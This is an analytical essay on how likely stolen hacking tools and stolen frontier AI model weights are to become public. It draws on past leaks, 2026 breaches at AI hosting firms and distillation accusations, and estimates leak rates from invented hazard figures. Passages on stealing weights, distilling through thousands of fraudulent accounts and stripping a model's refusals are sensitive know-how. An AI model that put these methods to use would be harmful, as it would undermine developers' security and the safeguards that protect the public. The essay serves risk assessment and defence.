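The NSA, the CIA and Hacking Team wanted to keep their tools secret, but in each case someone stole the tools and the new holder chose to publish them. The Shadow Brokers could have gone on using the NSA's tools instead, and Phineas Fisher could have sold Hacking Team's exploits.

For thefts like these, the chance of a public release is the chance that a holder loses a copy times the chance that whoever gets it publishes. If a holder has a 5 per cent chance of losing a copy in a year, and one recipient in five publishes (both figures invented), the chance of a release through that holder is 1 per cent a year. Good security reduces the chance of a loss, but the chance of publication depends on the thieves, many of whom do not want to publish. Buckeye and APT31 kept captured American tools for their own use. In 2018 Israeli prosecutors charged a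 former employee of the spyware company NSO Group with copying its software and trying to sell it for $50 million in cryptocurrency. The intended buyer informed the company, and the software never became public.

A holder can also publish its own tool. On 12 May 2026, what seems to be the complete source code of Shai-Hulud, a kit for stealing passwords and tampering with software packages, appeared on GitHub. Datadog Security Labs' *Shai-hulud Goes Open Source* (2026) attributes the kit to a criminal group called TeamPCP. A note signed with the group's name listed the settings to change before running the kit. The group may have wanted attention, or it may have wanted other people to use the kit so that its own attacks would be hard to tell from theirs. Better security would not have prevented this release, because nobody had to steal the code.

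A private hacking tool can become public by accident, without anyone stealing it or deciding to release it. Censys found a server in Frankfurt where one of DarkSword's operators had left a folder open to anyone who visited. The folder contained the operator's command history and some of their own tools. The operator's copy of DarkSword was already public by then, but a private tool in that folder would have been just as easy to read.

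### The secrets of Chinese hacking contractors

Several contractors that work for the Chinese state have lost control of their files. The best-documented case is i-Soon, also called Anxun, which sold hacking services to police and intelligence agencies. In February 2024 an unknown person posted more than 500 of its files on GitHub. The files included staff chats, contracts, lists of victims, and manuals for software that could control phones and computers remotely, but not the software itself in usable form.

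In March 2025, American prosecutors announced charges against eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. In *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked*, Cimpanu (2025) counts all ten as i-Soon employees.

Cimpanu's article is mainly about a leak from KnownSec, a Beijing security company that works for the Chinese military and police. In early November 2025, an unknown person uploaded more than 12,000 of its documents to GitHub, but the upload disappeared before it could circulate widely. The newest documents dated from 2023, so whoever took them may have waited two years or held back later ones.

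Very few people seem to have obtained the full set. DomainTools' *THE KNOWNSEC LEAK* (2026) relies on images of 65 documents that one downloader had posted elsewhere. Resecurity's *Knownsec Data Breach* uses what the company describes as the complete data, which sellers had offered on criminal forums in November and again in December. The GitHub upload briefly made the files public, while the later sales transferred them to buyers. Within days of the upload, most of the files were again unavailable to most people. This can happen if hardly anyone downloads a release before it disappears, but nobody can count on it.

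Resecurity suspects that a disloyal employee leaked the material. Its public evidence is thin and includes a guess by an anonymous forum user, and Cimpanu thought hackers could also have been responsible. The sources also differ about the contents. Resecurity lists hacking tools among the leaked material but describes only their functions and specifications. DomainTools also learned about the products from manuals and slides. One product, Un-Mail, breaks into web-based email accounts and copies their contents. Cimpanu reports a researcher's assessment that the supposed cyber weapons were ordinary remote-access programs of the kind police forces buy everywhere. A competent attacker would learn little new from a description of such a program.

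A possible third case followed in August 2026. A seller on two criminal forums advertised files from Integrity Technology Group, a Beijing company under American and European sanctions for supporting hackers who work for the Chinese state. According to KELA's *Alleged Integrity Technology Group Data Leak* (2026), the seller announced four days later that the data had been sold. The seller's samples were seven documents and five images, including a payment agreement with a Chinese military unit. No government has confirmed the theft, and the seller had opened both forum accounts that month. If the files are genuine, only the samples became public.

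These cases suggest that Chinese contractors are poor at protecting their documents. They are weaker evidence that the contractors are poor at protecting working tools, which a company may keep on a separate network, although doing so did not protect Trenchant's or Hacking Team's tools. An employee angry enough to publish a contractor's chats might also have published its code, given access to it.

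### From cases to leak rates

As with laboratory escapes and nuclear thefts, dividing the number of events by the number of holder-years gives an average rate. Suppose, for illustration, that ten Chinese contractors have each worked for the state for ten years, which makes 100 holder-years. Counting the i-Soon and KnownSec documents as two releases gives

2 ÷ 100 = 0.02,

or 2 per cent a year. Two events are very few, so the true rate could be quite different. At a rate of 0.24 per cent, there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing two or more releases in 100 holder-years. At 7.2 per cent, there would be only a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing two or fewer. The 95 per cent range therefore runs from about 0.2 to 7 per cent.

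The contractors had no releases if only working tools count, but their release rate could still be above zero. If the rate is h per holder-year, the chance of no release in 100 holder-years is e⁻¹⁰⁰ʰ. That chance falls to 5 per cent when h is 0.03, so 100 holder-years without a release are compatible with a rate of up to about 3 per cent a year. Lowering that limit to 0.3 per cent would require 1,000 holder-years without a release.

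The same method works for states and spyware vendors, but it requires an estimate of how many there are. In January 2017 American intelligence chiefs told the Senate that more than 30 countries were developing the means to attack computer networks. In *Mythical Beasts and Where to Find Them* (2024), the Atlantic Council, an American research organisation, counted 49 spyware vendors active at some time between 1992 and 2023. Each vendor may not have been active throughout, and the figure of ten years per vendor used here is an assumption.

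The count includes four releases of state tools. Two are the Shadow Brokers and Vault 7. In 2019, someone calling themselves Lab Dookhtegan posted the code of several tools used by an Iranian state group. In 2025, hackers published files from an operator linked to North Korea. The files included compiled attack programs, according to DomainTools' *Inside the Kimsuky Leak* (2025). The vendor releases are Hacking Team and Gamma. Gamma, which made the FinFisher spyware, lost documents and some source code in 2014.

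| Holders counted | Releases | Holder-years | Releases per 100 holder-years | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA and CIA, 2016 to 2025 | 2 | 20 | 10 | 1.2 to 36 |
| 30 states, 2016 to 2025 | 4 | 300 | 1.3 | 0.4 to 3.4 |
| 49 vendors, ten years each | 2 | 490 | 0.4 | 0.05 to 1.5 |

The highest rate in the table is about 25 times the lowest. The NSA and the CIA are surely not the most careless holders. They have their own row only because they had famous leaks, and starting the count in 2016, the year of the auction, inflates their rate further. The middle row is fairer, although it crudely treats each state as a single holder when many have several hacking agencies. DarkSword falls just outside the period. Adding it, and another 30 holder-years for 2026, would raise the middle rate from 1.3 to 1.5.

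The vendors' row is based on even less evidence than it seems to be, because Phineas Fisher claimed both break-ins, and two releases by one person are hardly independent. If that person had chosen another cause, the vendors might have had no releases. Even then, the rate could be as high as 0.6 per 100 holder-years.

### What the counts leave out

Nobody has a complete list of holders. In July 2026 investigators identified a Chinese contractor that had apparently built tools for state hackers in secret, according to Cimpanu's *New Chinese cyber contractor identified* (2026). If an analyst knows about only half the holders, and the others have had no releases, the true leak rate is half the estimate. Some releases go unnoticed, however, which makes the estimate too low. If nobody had recognised the KnownSec files during their short time on GitHub, that release would be missing from the count.

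As with Grimes's three scandals, the famous cases are the ones that became public, so a release rate calculated from them alone can be far too high. DarkSword's three identified users had the kit for a combined total of about 12 months, or one holder-year, between Google's first sightings and the day the leak became known. One release in one holder-year would be an alarming rate. Suppose, however, that 50 similar kits each had four holders for six months, and only one kit leaked. The true rate would be one release in 100 holder-years, but an analyst who had heard only of the leaked kit would count one release in two holder-years, a rate 50 times too high.

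Recent years also look safer than they were, because the holder of a stolen copy may wait before publishing it. WikiLeaks waited ten months, and the Shadow Brokers or their source waited perhaps three years. A copy stolen in 2025 may not become public until 2028, but an analyst in 2026 would already have counted 2025 as a year without a release.

Finally, the table counts any release by a holder, but the question is usually whether one particular capability will be released. The NSA presumably had many tools that the Shadow Brokers never published. If a typical release exposes a fifth of a holder's tools, a rate of 1.3 releases per 100 holder-years becomes about 0.3 for any one tool. The rate for the most valuable tools may be lower if they are better protected, or higher if they are more attractive to thieves.

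These errors don't reliably cancel out. About 1 release per 100 holder-years is a reasonable starting value for a state agency, but 0.1 and 5 are also easy to defend. The records can't show that vendors are more careful than states, or that contractors are worse than either. Even an intelligence agency's security doesn't reduce a holder's leak rate to zero, since two of the best-funded agencies in the world lost their tools within a few years of each other.

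### When someone else finds the same flaw

An exploit can also lose its secrecy without leaking if another researcher finds the same flaw. Ablon and Bogart of RAND, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), studied more than 200 zero-day exploits from a private source. They estimated that after a year, outsiders had found and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in a typical stockpile. Herr, Schneier and Morris, in *Taking Stock* (2017), used public records of flaws in browsers and phones and concluded that other researchers find 15 to 20 per cent of such flaws again within a year. The rate may be higher in the second sample because many people search the same popular browsers for flaws.

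When two groups attack the same flaw, they may have copies of one tool, or they may have found the flaw independently. Matching code can show that the tool was copied, as it did for Jian and for the DarkSword websites. An analyst who treats every shared flaw as evidence of a copied tool will overestimate both the transfer rate and the leak rate.

The number of holders has little effect on the chance that an outsider finds the flaw, but it does affect which happens first. Suppose each holder has a hazard of 0.01 and rediscovery has a hazard of 0.059, which corresponds to RAND's 5.7 per cent a year. If the rates stay constant, the chance that n holders let the tool become public before anyone rediscovers the flaw is

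0.01n ÷ (0.01n + 0.059).

This is 15 per cent for one holder, 40 per cent for four and 77 per cent for twenty. If the rediscovery rate were 15 per cent a year, the figure for four holders would be 20 per cent.

An outsider who finds the flaw first can report it, which gives the software's maker time to issue a patch before the tool becomes public.

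## Who would hold stolen model weights, and what would make them public

No patch can disable a stolen AI model, and how soon it becomes public depends partly on who has a copy. The likely holders want the weights for different reasons, and some would lose much more than others if everyone had them.

| Holder | Why it would want a copy | Who could reach the files | What it gains from |
|---|---|---|---|
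| Intelligence service that stole the weights | To use and study the model unobserved | Its hackers, analysts and system administrators | Secrecy |
| Military agency | Cyber operations, planning, weapons research | Staff and suppliers of its data centres | Secrecy |
| National AI company | To improve its own models | Researchers, engineers, hosting staff | Secrecy about the theft, but often release of its own models |
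| Hosting or hacking contractor | To run or adapt the model for a customer | Employees and the contractor's own suppliers | Secrecy, while the contract lasts |
| Client state | To have a leading model that no supplier can switch off | Its agencies and their contractors | Usually secrecy |
| Proxy | Attacks, resale, extortion or a political cause | Members and their associates | Either, depending on the group |

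### Holders inside the thief's own state

An intelligence service benefits most from stolen weights while the developer doesn't know about the theft. *The AI in APT* (Sarah A, 2026) compares this to the British codebreakers of the Second World War, who read German messages while German commanders still trusted their Enigma machines. A service that has the weights of a model its opponents rely on can search in private for inputs that make the model fail. It would lose much of that advantage if the developer found out and replaced the model.

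Banerjee's *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a list of motives he says he wrote hastily, gives two more reasons for a state to keep quiet. Being exposed as the thief of an American frontier model would hurt it diplomatically. Developers would also tighten their security, so the state might not get another chance to steal weights, although Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if it got many.

A military agency has similar reasons for secrecy. *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article in The Cipher Brief, points out that the Chinese military already uses American open-source models and expects it to use stolen models too, for example to find zero-day flaws. If commanders want the model to work when their communications fail, they need copies at several sites, and each site adds people who can reach the files. A full-size model needs racks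 of servers and would probably stay in a few data centres, so equipment captured in the field is more likely to contain a smaller model.

A state that wants better models would probably share the weights with one of its AI companies. According to Banerjee, the weights reveal the model's structure but little about how the developer trained it. The company would gain more by using the model to help with research or produce training data than by studying the weights. Banerjee therefore considers an unreleased model that its developer uses internally particularly valuable if it speeds up AI research.

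Model weights are hard to keep secret at an AI company because many researchers may need them for experiments. In the conference talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025) said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, though she expected the practice to decline.

The Standard's *Data from Chinese AI firm MiniMax accessed by unidentified parties, researcher says* gives some evidence of how one Chinese AI company handles other confidential material. It describes a test in which the security firm Dragos sent AI providers nearly 2 million requests containing secret web links and test logins. One link sent to MiniMax turned up weeks later in a chat channel on Feishu, a Chinese workplace app, and devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened it. MiniMax replied that its security system had collected links and opened some of them to check for threats, and that it had found no evidence,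 in the requests it examined, that outsiders had seen customers' conversations. The case concerns customer data, and a company may guard model weights much more carefully.

### Contractors, clients and proxies

A holder without enough suitable hardware may pay a contractor to run the model. *"Black October" for AI Developer Platforms* (Read and McCarthy, 2026) counts at least nine platforms for AI developers that disclosed security incidents in October 2026. Infobae's *Una ola de ciberataques afecta a plataformas de inteligencia artificial* (2026) puts the number at 14 or more by early November. In several cases, the attackers wanted keys that would let them use AI models at someone else's expense. These incidents show that hosting companies are attractive targets, but they don't give a leak rate because nobody has counted all the platforms that could have been attacked.

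Contractors may also share a weakness. The Block's *NEAR AI says SGLang vulnerability exposed user account details in security breach* (2026) describes an attacker who used a flaw in SGLang, free software for running AI models, to run code on one of NEAR AI's servers. The company used confidential computing, which protects data even from the server's owner, but this doesn't help when the software inside the protected area has a flaw. The Block does not report any theft of weights, but an intruder who controls the software running a model may be able to copy the model. If several holders used SGLang, the same flaw could lead to leaks from any of them.

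A hacking contractor needs a copy of the weights to retrain the model for its work. The company has to keep the weights secret to keep its contract, but an employee may gain more by selling a copy, as Peter Williams did with Trenchant's exploits.

Client states might buy the weights or receive them as a favour. Banerjee suggests that a country might pay more than $100 million, but he doubts the weights would be worth that much if open-weight models are only a couple of months behind. The supplier could also keep the files and let the client use the model over a network, which would create no new holder. The client may refuse, because the supplier could then read its questions and cut off the service. A client with its own copy has less reason to guard it than the thief, since the thief would get most of the blame for a leak.

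Criminal proxy services can make money without publishing anything. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) describes Jet Night, which sells unlimited use of leading models for about $60 a month. Google's researchers believe it can make a profit only by using stolen keys, which the victims can revoke. A criminal group with the weights and enough hardware could sell similar access that no victim could revoke, and it would lose customers if the weights became freely available.

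An extortion gang that threatens to publish stolen weights has a reason to do so if the developer refuses to pay, because its next victim will be more likely to believe the threat. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* quotes a Google report that lists model weights among the targets for espionage, extortion and the theft of computing resources. Hacktivists might publish the weights because they think everyone should have the model. Banerjee considers it very unlikely that such groups could steal frontier weights themselves, but they could receive a copy from someone else.

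### When a holder would choose to publish

A holder that acts on its interests will publish if the gain from release, G, exceeds the value of keeping the secret plus the expected cost of being caught:

G > V + q × D,

where V is what continued secrecy is worth to the holder, q is the chance that others trace the release to it, and D is the damage if they do.

A holder could gain from publishing the weights by hurting a rival's business. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) observes that American developers have invested hundreds of billions of dollars and would suffer if a Chinese laboratory took value from their work and gave it away. China's developers have less revenue to lose, since the six leading ones together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American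 chips*. Banerjee notes that a thief couldn't compete by selling access, because the American companies can run models more cheaply, but giving the weights away requires no servers.

Still, publishing stolen weights may be an ineffective way to undercut their developer. Large companies would hesitate to build products on weights they had no right to use, and the developer could respond by releasing a better model. Its most cautious and profitable customers might therefore stay.

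A thief could also release the weights to hide its role in the theft. Once anyone can download them, having a copy no longer proves that a state stole them. But a release would also reveal the theft to the developer, so a thief that nobody suspects would lose more than it gained. The motive makes more sense after the developer has discovered the theft and started looking for the culprit.

The chance of tracing a release depends on what the developer did before the theft. Banerjee suggests training the model to respond to a secret phrase, so that the developer can recognise the model if it becomes public. This would show whose model it was, but not which holder released it, because every copy of the stolen file would respond to the same phrase. The thief could identify that holder only by putting a different mark in each copy it gave away.

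Suppose, for illustration, that secrecy is worth $10 million a month to a holder until an equally good open-weight model appears. Publishing the weights would hurt a rival and gain the holder $25 million, but it carries a one in five chance of being caught and losing $50 million, which is an expected loss of $10 million. With four months left, keeping the secret is worth $40 million plus the $10 million expected loss avoided, or $50 million, so the holder stays quiet. With one month left, it is worth only $20 million, so the holder publishes. In practice, the gain from publishing would also shrink over time, since an older model does less damage to the rival's business, though an ideological motive may not shrink at all.

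### NovelAI, LLaMA and Miqu

Three well-known leaks of weights happened when models were much weaker and their owners had less reason to protect them. In October 2022, intruders broke into the code repositories of NovelAI, an American company that sold AI-generated stories and pictures. The weights of its image model soon circulated as a torrent, which users download from each other instead of from a central server. Hobbyists blended the weights into many later anime image models, often without naming the source.

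LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta, leaked without a known break-in. Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023) reports that Meta meant the models only for approved researchers, officials and members of civil society. In early March 2023, about a week after Meta began taking requests for access, someone posted a torrent of the models on 4chan, an anonymous forum. The files presumably came from someone with approved access. In July, Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download, so the leak gave the public access to a model of this kind four and a half months early.

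Weights can leak within a week even if no holder is especially careless. Suppose Meta had approved 500 people (an invented number) and each had a hazard of 0.1 a year. Their combined hazard would be 50 a year, so the average wait for a leak would be 1/50 of a year, or about seven days. The chance of a leak within the first week would be 62 per cent.

In January 2024 an anonymous user uploaded a language model called "Miqu" to Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Arthur Mensch, the head of the French developer Mistral, confirmed that it was an old Mistral model. He blamed an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer with early access, and said that the copy carried a watermark. He jokingly suggested that the uploader might credit Mistral, and did not demand the model's removal.

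In both the LLaMA and Miqu leaks, the likely source was someone with permission to use the files. The recipients had little to fear from a leak, unlike intelligence officers, who could go to prison, and neither developer treated its model as a state secret. A leak rate based on these cases would probably be too high for a spy agency, but it might be reasonable for a careless contractor or a proxy.

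### Breaches in 2026

By early December 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed the theft of a leading closed model's weights. This is only weak evidence that none had happened, since a developer may not notice that someone has copied its files.

The most prominent case of unauthorised use involved Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to about 40 companies because of the model's hacking abilities. Fortune (2026) describes an April report that a group had been using it through the systems of an Anthropic supplier. Anthropic said it was investigating. David Lindner, a security executive, thought thousands of people at the approved companies probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable. But as far as anyone has reported, the group could only use the model and had no copy of the weights, so it was not a holder.

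The breaches at Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers, involved model weights. The company discovered an intrusion on 6 October, and its first bulletin reported no evidence that the intruder had reached any models, according to Infobae. On 9 November, it announced that the intrusion had affected "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts (Claims Journal, *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). Until that announcement, a customer relying on the first bulletin could have thought its model was safe.

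Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, writes that investigators blamed a well-known criminal group that was after money. On 24 October an intruder also reached Fireworks' development machines through the cloud provider that hosted them. A company that entrusted its weights to Fireworks was therefore also relying on the security of that cloud provider, which it may never have dealt with.

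Inc. Russia and Seyfferth (2026), in *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen*, list model weights among the data compromised at Fireworks AI. Fireworks gives developers access to open models, so many of the affected weights were probably customers' own versions of those models. Nobody has reported that the weights included a leading closed model or that they became public. If the intruders copied usable files, then criminals obtained the weights.

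The intruders then attacked a customer, the coding company Cursor. According to Inc. Russia, Cursor said the attacker obtained an access key that Cursor had given to Fireworks, and later used exposed credentials to publish a malicious extension. A thief who broke into a contractor for some other purpose could similarly find stolen weights there.

### How weights differ from exploits

A frontier model's weights can take up terabytes, which makes them harder to steal unnoticed or post by mistake than an exploit that fits in an email. GitHub, where DarkSword appeared, blocks ordinary files larger than 100 megabytes. But thieves can compress weights considerably if they accept a slightly worse model, so size offers less protection than the original figure suggests. Size also does little to stop people downloading the files after a release, since two terabytes take about 44 hours at 100 megabits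 a second.

A group that uses stolen weights to write an exploit sends its victims only the exploit. The model stays on the group's own servers, so victims can't capture it as Buckeye may have captured American tools. But the weights have to be loaded onto those servers, often by contractors and with software that may have flaws.

A holder loses less by publishing stolen weights than by publishing an exploit, which a patch may make useless. A state that publishes stolen weights loses its exclusive access, but its own copy works as well as before.

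The hardware needed to run the model mostly affects how much harm a holder can do. Just loading a two-terabyte model takes at least 25 AI chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Storing each number at a quarter of the precision reduces that to seven chips, but may make the model somewhat less accurate. Miqu leaked in a reduced form of this kind. At an assumed rent of $3 an hour per chip, the full model costs $75 an hour to run and the smaller one $21. A small criminal group can afford this for a few tasks, but running thousands of copies at once would require thousands of chips. Even states can be short of chips. The United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China, according to an estimate by 80,000 Hours.

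| How weights differ from exploits | Effect on the leak rate | Effect on the harm after release |
|---|---|---|
| Files are much larger | Lowers it, less so after compression | Little |
| Victims don't receive a copy | Lowers it | None |
| Running the model takes many servers, often a contractor's | Raises it | None |
| No patch can disable the model | Raises it, because the holder loses less by publishing | Makes the harm last longer |
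| Downloaders need expensive hardware | Little | Limits the number of people who can use it |
| Open-weight models catch up | Raises it as secrecy loses its value | Reduces it |

The table does not show whether weights leak more or less often than exploits overall. The leak rate could be lower for an intelligence service that runs the model in its own isolated data centre, because the files are large and victims have no contact with them. A contractor with dozens of engineers and an outside cloud provider has less of that protection.

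### How long before open-weight models catch up

Estimates differ on how far the best open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that put the gap at 6 to 12 months. In May 2026 the research organisation Epoch AI put it at about four months. Later that year, 80,000 Hours estimated that the best Chinese models, most of which are open-weight, were six and a half months behind American ones across dozens of tests. These figures cover different dates and groups of models, so they don't show that the gap is growing.

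A leak gives the public a head start only if it happens before the open-weight models catch up. Let L be the gap in months, m the number of months before the developer's own release that the thief took the model, and t the number of months from the theft to the leak. The head start is then

L + m − t.

If a thief takes a model three months before its release, the head start in months is:

| Time from theft to leak | Gap of 4 months | Gap of 6.5 months | Gap of 12 months |
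|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 6 | 8.5 | 14 |
| 6 months | 1 | 3.5 | 9 |
| 10 months | None | None | 5 |
| 3 years | None | None | None |

With downloadable models four to six and a half months behind, a stolen model that leaked after a delay as long as the one before Vault 7 or the Shadow Brokers' auction would be no better than what people could already download. Leaks therefore matter most when they happen quickly, as LLaMA's did.

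However, the gap in the most dangerous skills may be longer than the average gap across many tests. Casper and colleagues report that filtering the training data can greatly reduce a model's knowledge of biological weapons, although one attempt to filter the data for an OpenAI open-weight model was ineffective. If developers of open models filter successfully, their models could match a stolen one at programming but remain far behind it at helping someone make a pathogen. In that case, a leak years after the theft would still be harmful.

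Efforts to protect the closed models could also change the gap. If open-weight developers rely on copying the answers of American models, preventing that copying would widen the gap. Stolen weights would then keep their value for longer, and thieves would have a stronger reason to take them.

### Release through another company's model

A national AI company can make a stolen capability public without publishing the stolen files. It can train its own model on the stolen model's answers, which is called distillation, and publish the result under its own name. The Cipher Brief calls this theft and copying of American capabilities "take and transfer", and expects the resulting cheap models to undercut American companies.

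American agencies have accused Chinese companies of distilling AI models through access to a service, not with stolen weights. In a joint warning in September 2026, the FBI, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six China-based firms of extracting capabilities from the Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). CNN reports that the agencies named DeepSeek and Alibaba among the six and described distillation as the "critical core" of these companies' AI development.

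The agencies said the firms got around the American companies' restrictions by using resellers known as "transfer stations". Anthropic has separately accused three Chinese laboratories of holding more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough that each account could look fairly ordinary by itself. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign companies also buy records of other people's conversations with the models, which are harder for a developer to block because they come from legitimate accounts.

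China rejects the accusations. Its embassy in Washington called them a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, and its foreign ministry credited China's progress to self-reliance and scientific strength. After US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, China promised "countermeasures" if the United States used the claims to hold back China's development. Tom's Hardware also raises a charge of double standards, because American developers have trained models on pirated books. It cites a South China Morning Post claim that the American company Thinking Machines used Chinese and other models to produce early training data for its own.

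People can also use the word "distillation" too freely. After thieves took customers' AI keys from the programming tool OpenCode in October, the company described a large-scale distillation attack, according to Global Security Mag's *OpenCode breach exposes AI credentials, triggers unauthorized charges* (2026). But a surge in use doesn't show what the user did with the answers, and the thieves could equally have resold the access, as other criminals were doing at the time.

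A company with the stolen weights could distill the model more easily, because the developer could no longer close its accounts, limit the number of questions it asks or notice unusual patterns in them. The company could also remove the model's refusals and read everything it produces, including any reasoning the developer hides from customers. It would still need computing power to generate the answers and train on them, and its own model might copy some abilities poorly.

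By the definition used for a holder's leak rate, nothing has leaked when such a model appears, because the stolen files are still private. The effect on the public can nevertheless be much the same. Suppose a company has a hazard of 0.02 a year of letting the stolen files become public, and a hazard of 0.3 of publishing a model distilled from them. The chance that the files become public within a year is 2 per cent, but the chance of a direct or indirect release is

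1 − exp(−(0.02 + 0.3)) = 0.27,

or 27 per cent. Both hazards are invented, but the higher one reflects how Chinese AI companies already work, since most publish their best models.

To keep its advantage, the state could forbid the company to publish such a model. The company might object, because it needs new models to attract users and has an innocent explanation for any similarity to the American one. A developer that recognized its own model's habits in a Chinese release would struggle to prove that its weights were stolen, since the new model could have learned the same habits from ordinary customers' conversations with the developer's model. Training the original model to give a particular response to a secret phrase probably wouldn't help either, because the new model would be unlikely to learn that response unless the phrase appeared in its training data.

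## A worked estimate for stolen weights, and what lowers it

Suppose a state has stolen the weights of a leading AI model. It may keep the files to itself, share them with contractors, or go on to supply client states and proxies. Nobody has measured how often such holders let model weights become public, so the yearly chances in this table are illustrations:

| Who has a copy | Yearly chance of a leak for each | Release within a year | Release within four months |
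|---|---|---|---|
| One careful state | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| The same state and three contractors | 10% for each contractor | 29% | 11% |
| All of these, two client states and four proxies | 8% for each client, 25% for each proxy | 81% | 43% |

For the last row, the hazards of the ten holders add up to

0.0305 + 3 × 0.1054 + 2 × 0.0834 + 4 × 0.2877 = 1.664,

which gives a chance of 1 − exp(−1.664), or 81 per cent, in a year. Four months is a third of a year, so the chance is 1 − exp(−1.664 ÷ 3), or 43 per cent. The calculation assumes that every holder has its copy from the day of the theft and that the holders leak independently.

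The four-month column reflects roughly how long a released model stays ahead of the models anyone can download, based on Epoch AI's May 2026 estimate. After that, a leak of the stolen model would give the public little that it didn't already have. A model stolen three months before its release would stay ahead for seven months after the theft, and the three chances would be 2, 18 and 62 per cent.

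### How the inputs compare with recorded leaks

Most of these inputs are higher than the historical rates. State agencies had about 1.3 releases of hacking tools per 100 holder-years, with a 95 per cent range of 0.4 to 3.4. The careful state's 3 per cent is near the top of that range, and the client states' 8 per cent is well above it. Chinese contractors had about 2 releases of documents per 100 holder-years, assuming there were ten of them for ten years. They had no known release of a working tool. Proxies have no comparable record, so their 25 per cent is a guess.

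With the historical rates, the chance of a leak in a year from the state and its contractors falls from 29 to 7 per cent. The chance for all ten holders falls only from 81 to 71 per cent if the proxies stay at 25 per cent, but it falls to 16 per cent if the proxies are as careful as the contractors. The most alarming figure in the table therefore depends mainly on the proxies' rate, which is the input with the least evidence behind it.

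Weights may leak more often than the tools in the historical record, because a holder loses less by publishing them. But the historical rates count any release by a holder, and a holder may leak other secrets while keeping this model private.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows how the four-month chance changes under different assumptions:

| Assumption | State alone | State and contractors | All ten holders |
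|---|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 1% | 11% | 43% |
| Historical rates, proxies at 25% | 0.4% | 2% | 34% |
| Historical rates, proxies at 2% | 0.4% | 2% | 6% |
| Copies handed over in stages | 1% | 9% | 19% |
| Common causes within each group | 1% | 8% | 30% |
| Shared uncertainty about the rates | 1% | 11% | 37% |
| A few attackers who seek the weakest holder | 2% | 6% | 15% |

Handing over copies in stages makes a large difference over the shorter period. In that row, the contractors get the weights after one month, the client states after two and the proxies after three, so each proxy has only a month to leak them. Over a full year, the delay lowers the chance of a leak only from 81 to 73 per cent.

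In the row for common causes, half of each holder's hazard comes from an event that would expose every copy in its group, such as a flaw in software that all three contractors use. If we assume nothing about how the holders are connected, the chance of a public release from at least one of the ten within four months could be from 9 to 53 per cent.

The row for shared uncertainty assumes a 50 per cent chance that every hazard is a fifth of its assumed value and a 50 per cent chance that every hazard is 1.8 times that value. The average hazard doesn't change, but the chance of a leak is 11 per cent in the first case and 63 per cent in the second.

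The last row replaces all the leak rates with attempts by outside thieves, as in Bunn's model of nuclear theft. Together the thieves make one attempt a year, always on the weakest holder. An attempt leads to publication 5 per cent of the time against the careful state, 20 per cent against a contractor and 50 per cent against a proxy (all invented figures). The first proxy raises the risk a great deal, but the other three add nothing. A more realistic mixture keeps the same theft attempts and half of each original leak rate, to represent accidents and insiders. The four-month chance of publication for all ten holders is then 36 per cent.

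Changing one group's yearly leak chance at a time, from the original inputs, shows which groups matter most:

| Group whose leak chance changes | Four-month total if halved | Four-month total if doubled |
|---|---|---|
| Careful state | 42% | 43% |
| Three contractors | 39% | 49% |
| Two client states | 41% | 46% |
| Four proxies | 29% | 67% |

Once the state has shared the weights so widely, its own security hardly affects the total. If the proxies are as careful as the contractors, the total is 27 per cent, and halving or doubling the state's yearly chance still moves it by less than a percentage point.

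Under all these changes, a careful state that keeps the weights to itself has at most a 2 per cent chance of a leak in four months, and the full group's chance is at least nine times as high. But plausible changes reduce the 43 per cent figure to 6 per cent. If only outside thieves matter, not every further holder adds risk, because deleting three of the four proxies' copies would leave the total at 15 per cent.

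There seems to be no published forecast or expert estimate of the chance that stolen frontier weights become public. The nearest thing is a prediction market, *Will a Russian actor be publicly attributed with stealing weights*, which gives a 50 per cent chance of such an attribution before 2030. Its traders have bet only a small amount of play money. The market also covers only theft and public attribution, and a stolen model could stay private after both.

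### Comparing the possible remedies

A remedy can make theft less likely, reduce the number of holders, or lower the leak rate of each. To compare them, suppose the chance of a successful theft is 20 per cent (another invented figure) and the thief would then share the weights with all nine others:

| Change | Release within four months of a theft | Chance of a theft followed by such a release |
|---|---|---|
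| None | 43% | 8.5% |
| Theft is half as likely | 43% | 4.3% |
| Two proxies get copies instead of four | 30% | 6.1% |
| No proxy gets a copy | 16% | 3.1% |
| Every holder's hazard is halved | 24% | 4.8% |

In this example, keeping the weights away from proxies lowers the risk of public release more than halving the chance of theft would. But only the thief controls who gets a copy, while the developer can improve its own security without anyone's consent.

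### Preventing the first theft

Bunn argues that the great advantage of guarding nuclear material at its source is that its owners know where it is. Once it is stolen, it could be anywhere and is far harder to find. The same is true of model weights, but finding one stolen copy doesn't locate the others.

Developers can reduce the number of people able to copy the weights and still let staff do their work. RAND notes that most uses of a model don't require free access to the full file, so staff can use interfaces that let them run the model but not copy it. Weights are easier to protect this way than a model's design, which many more people need to know and an engineer can memorize.

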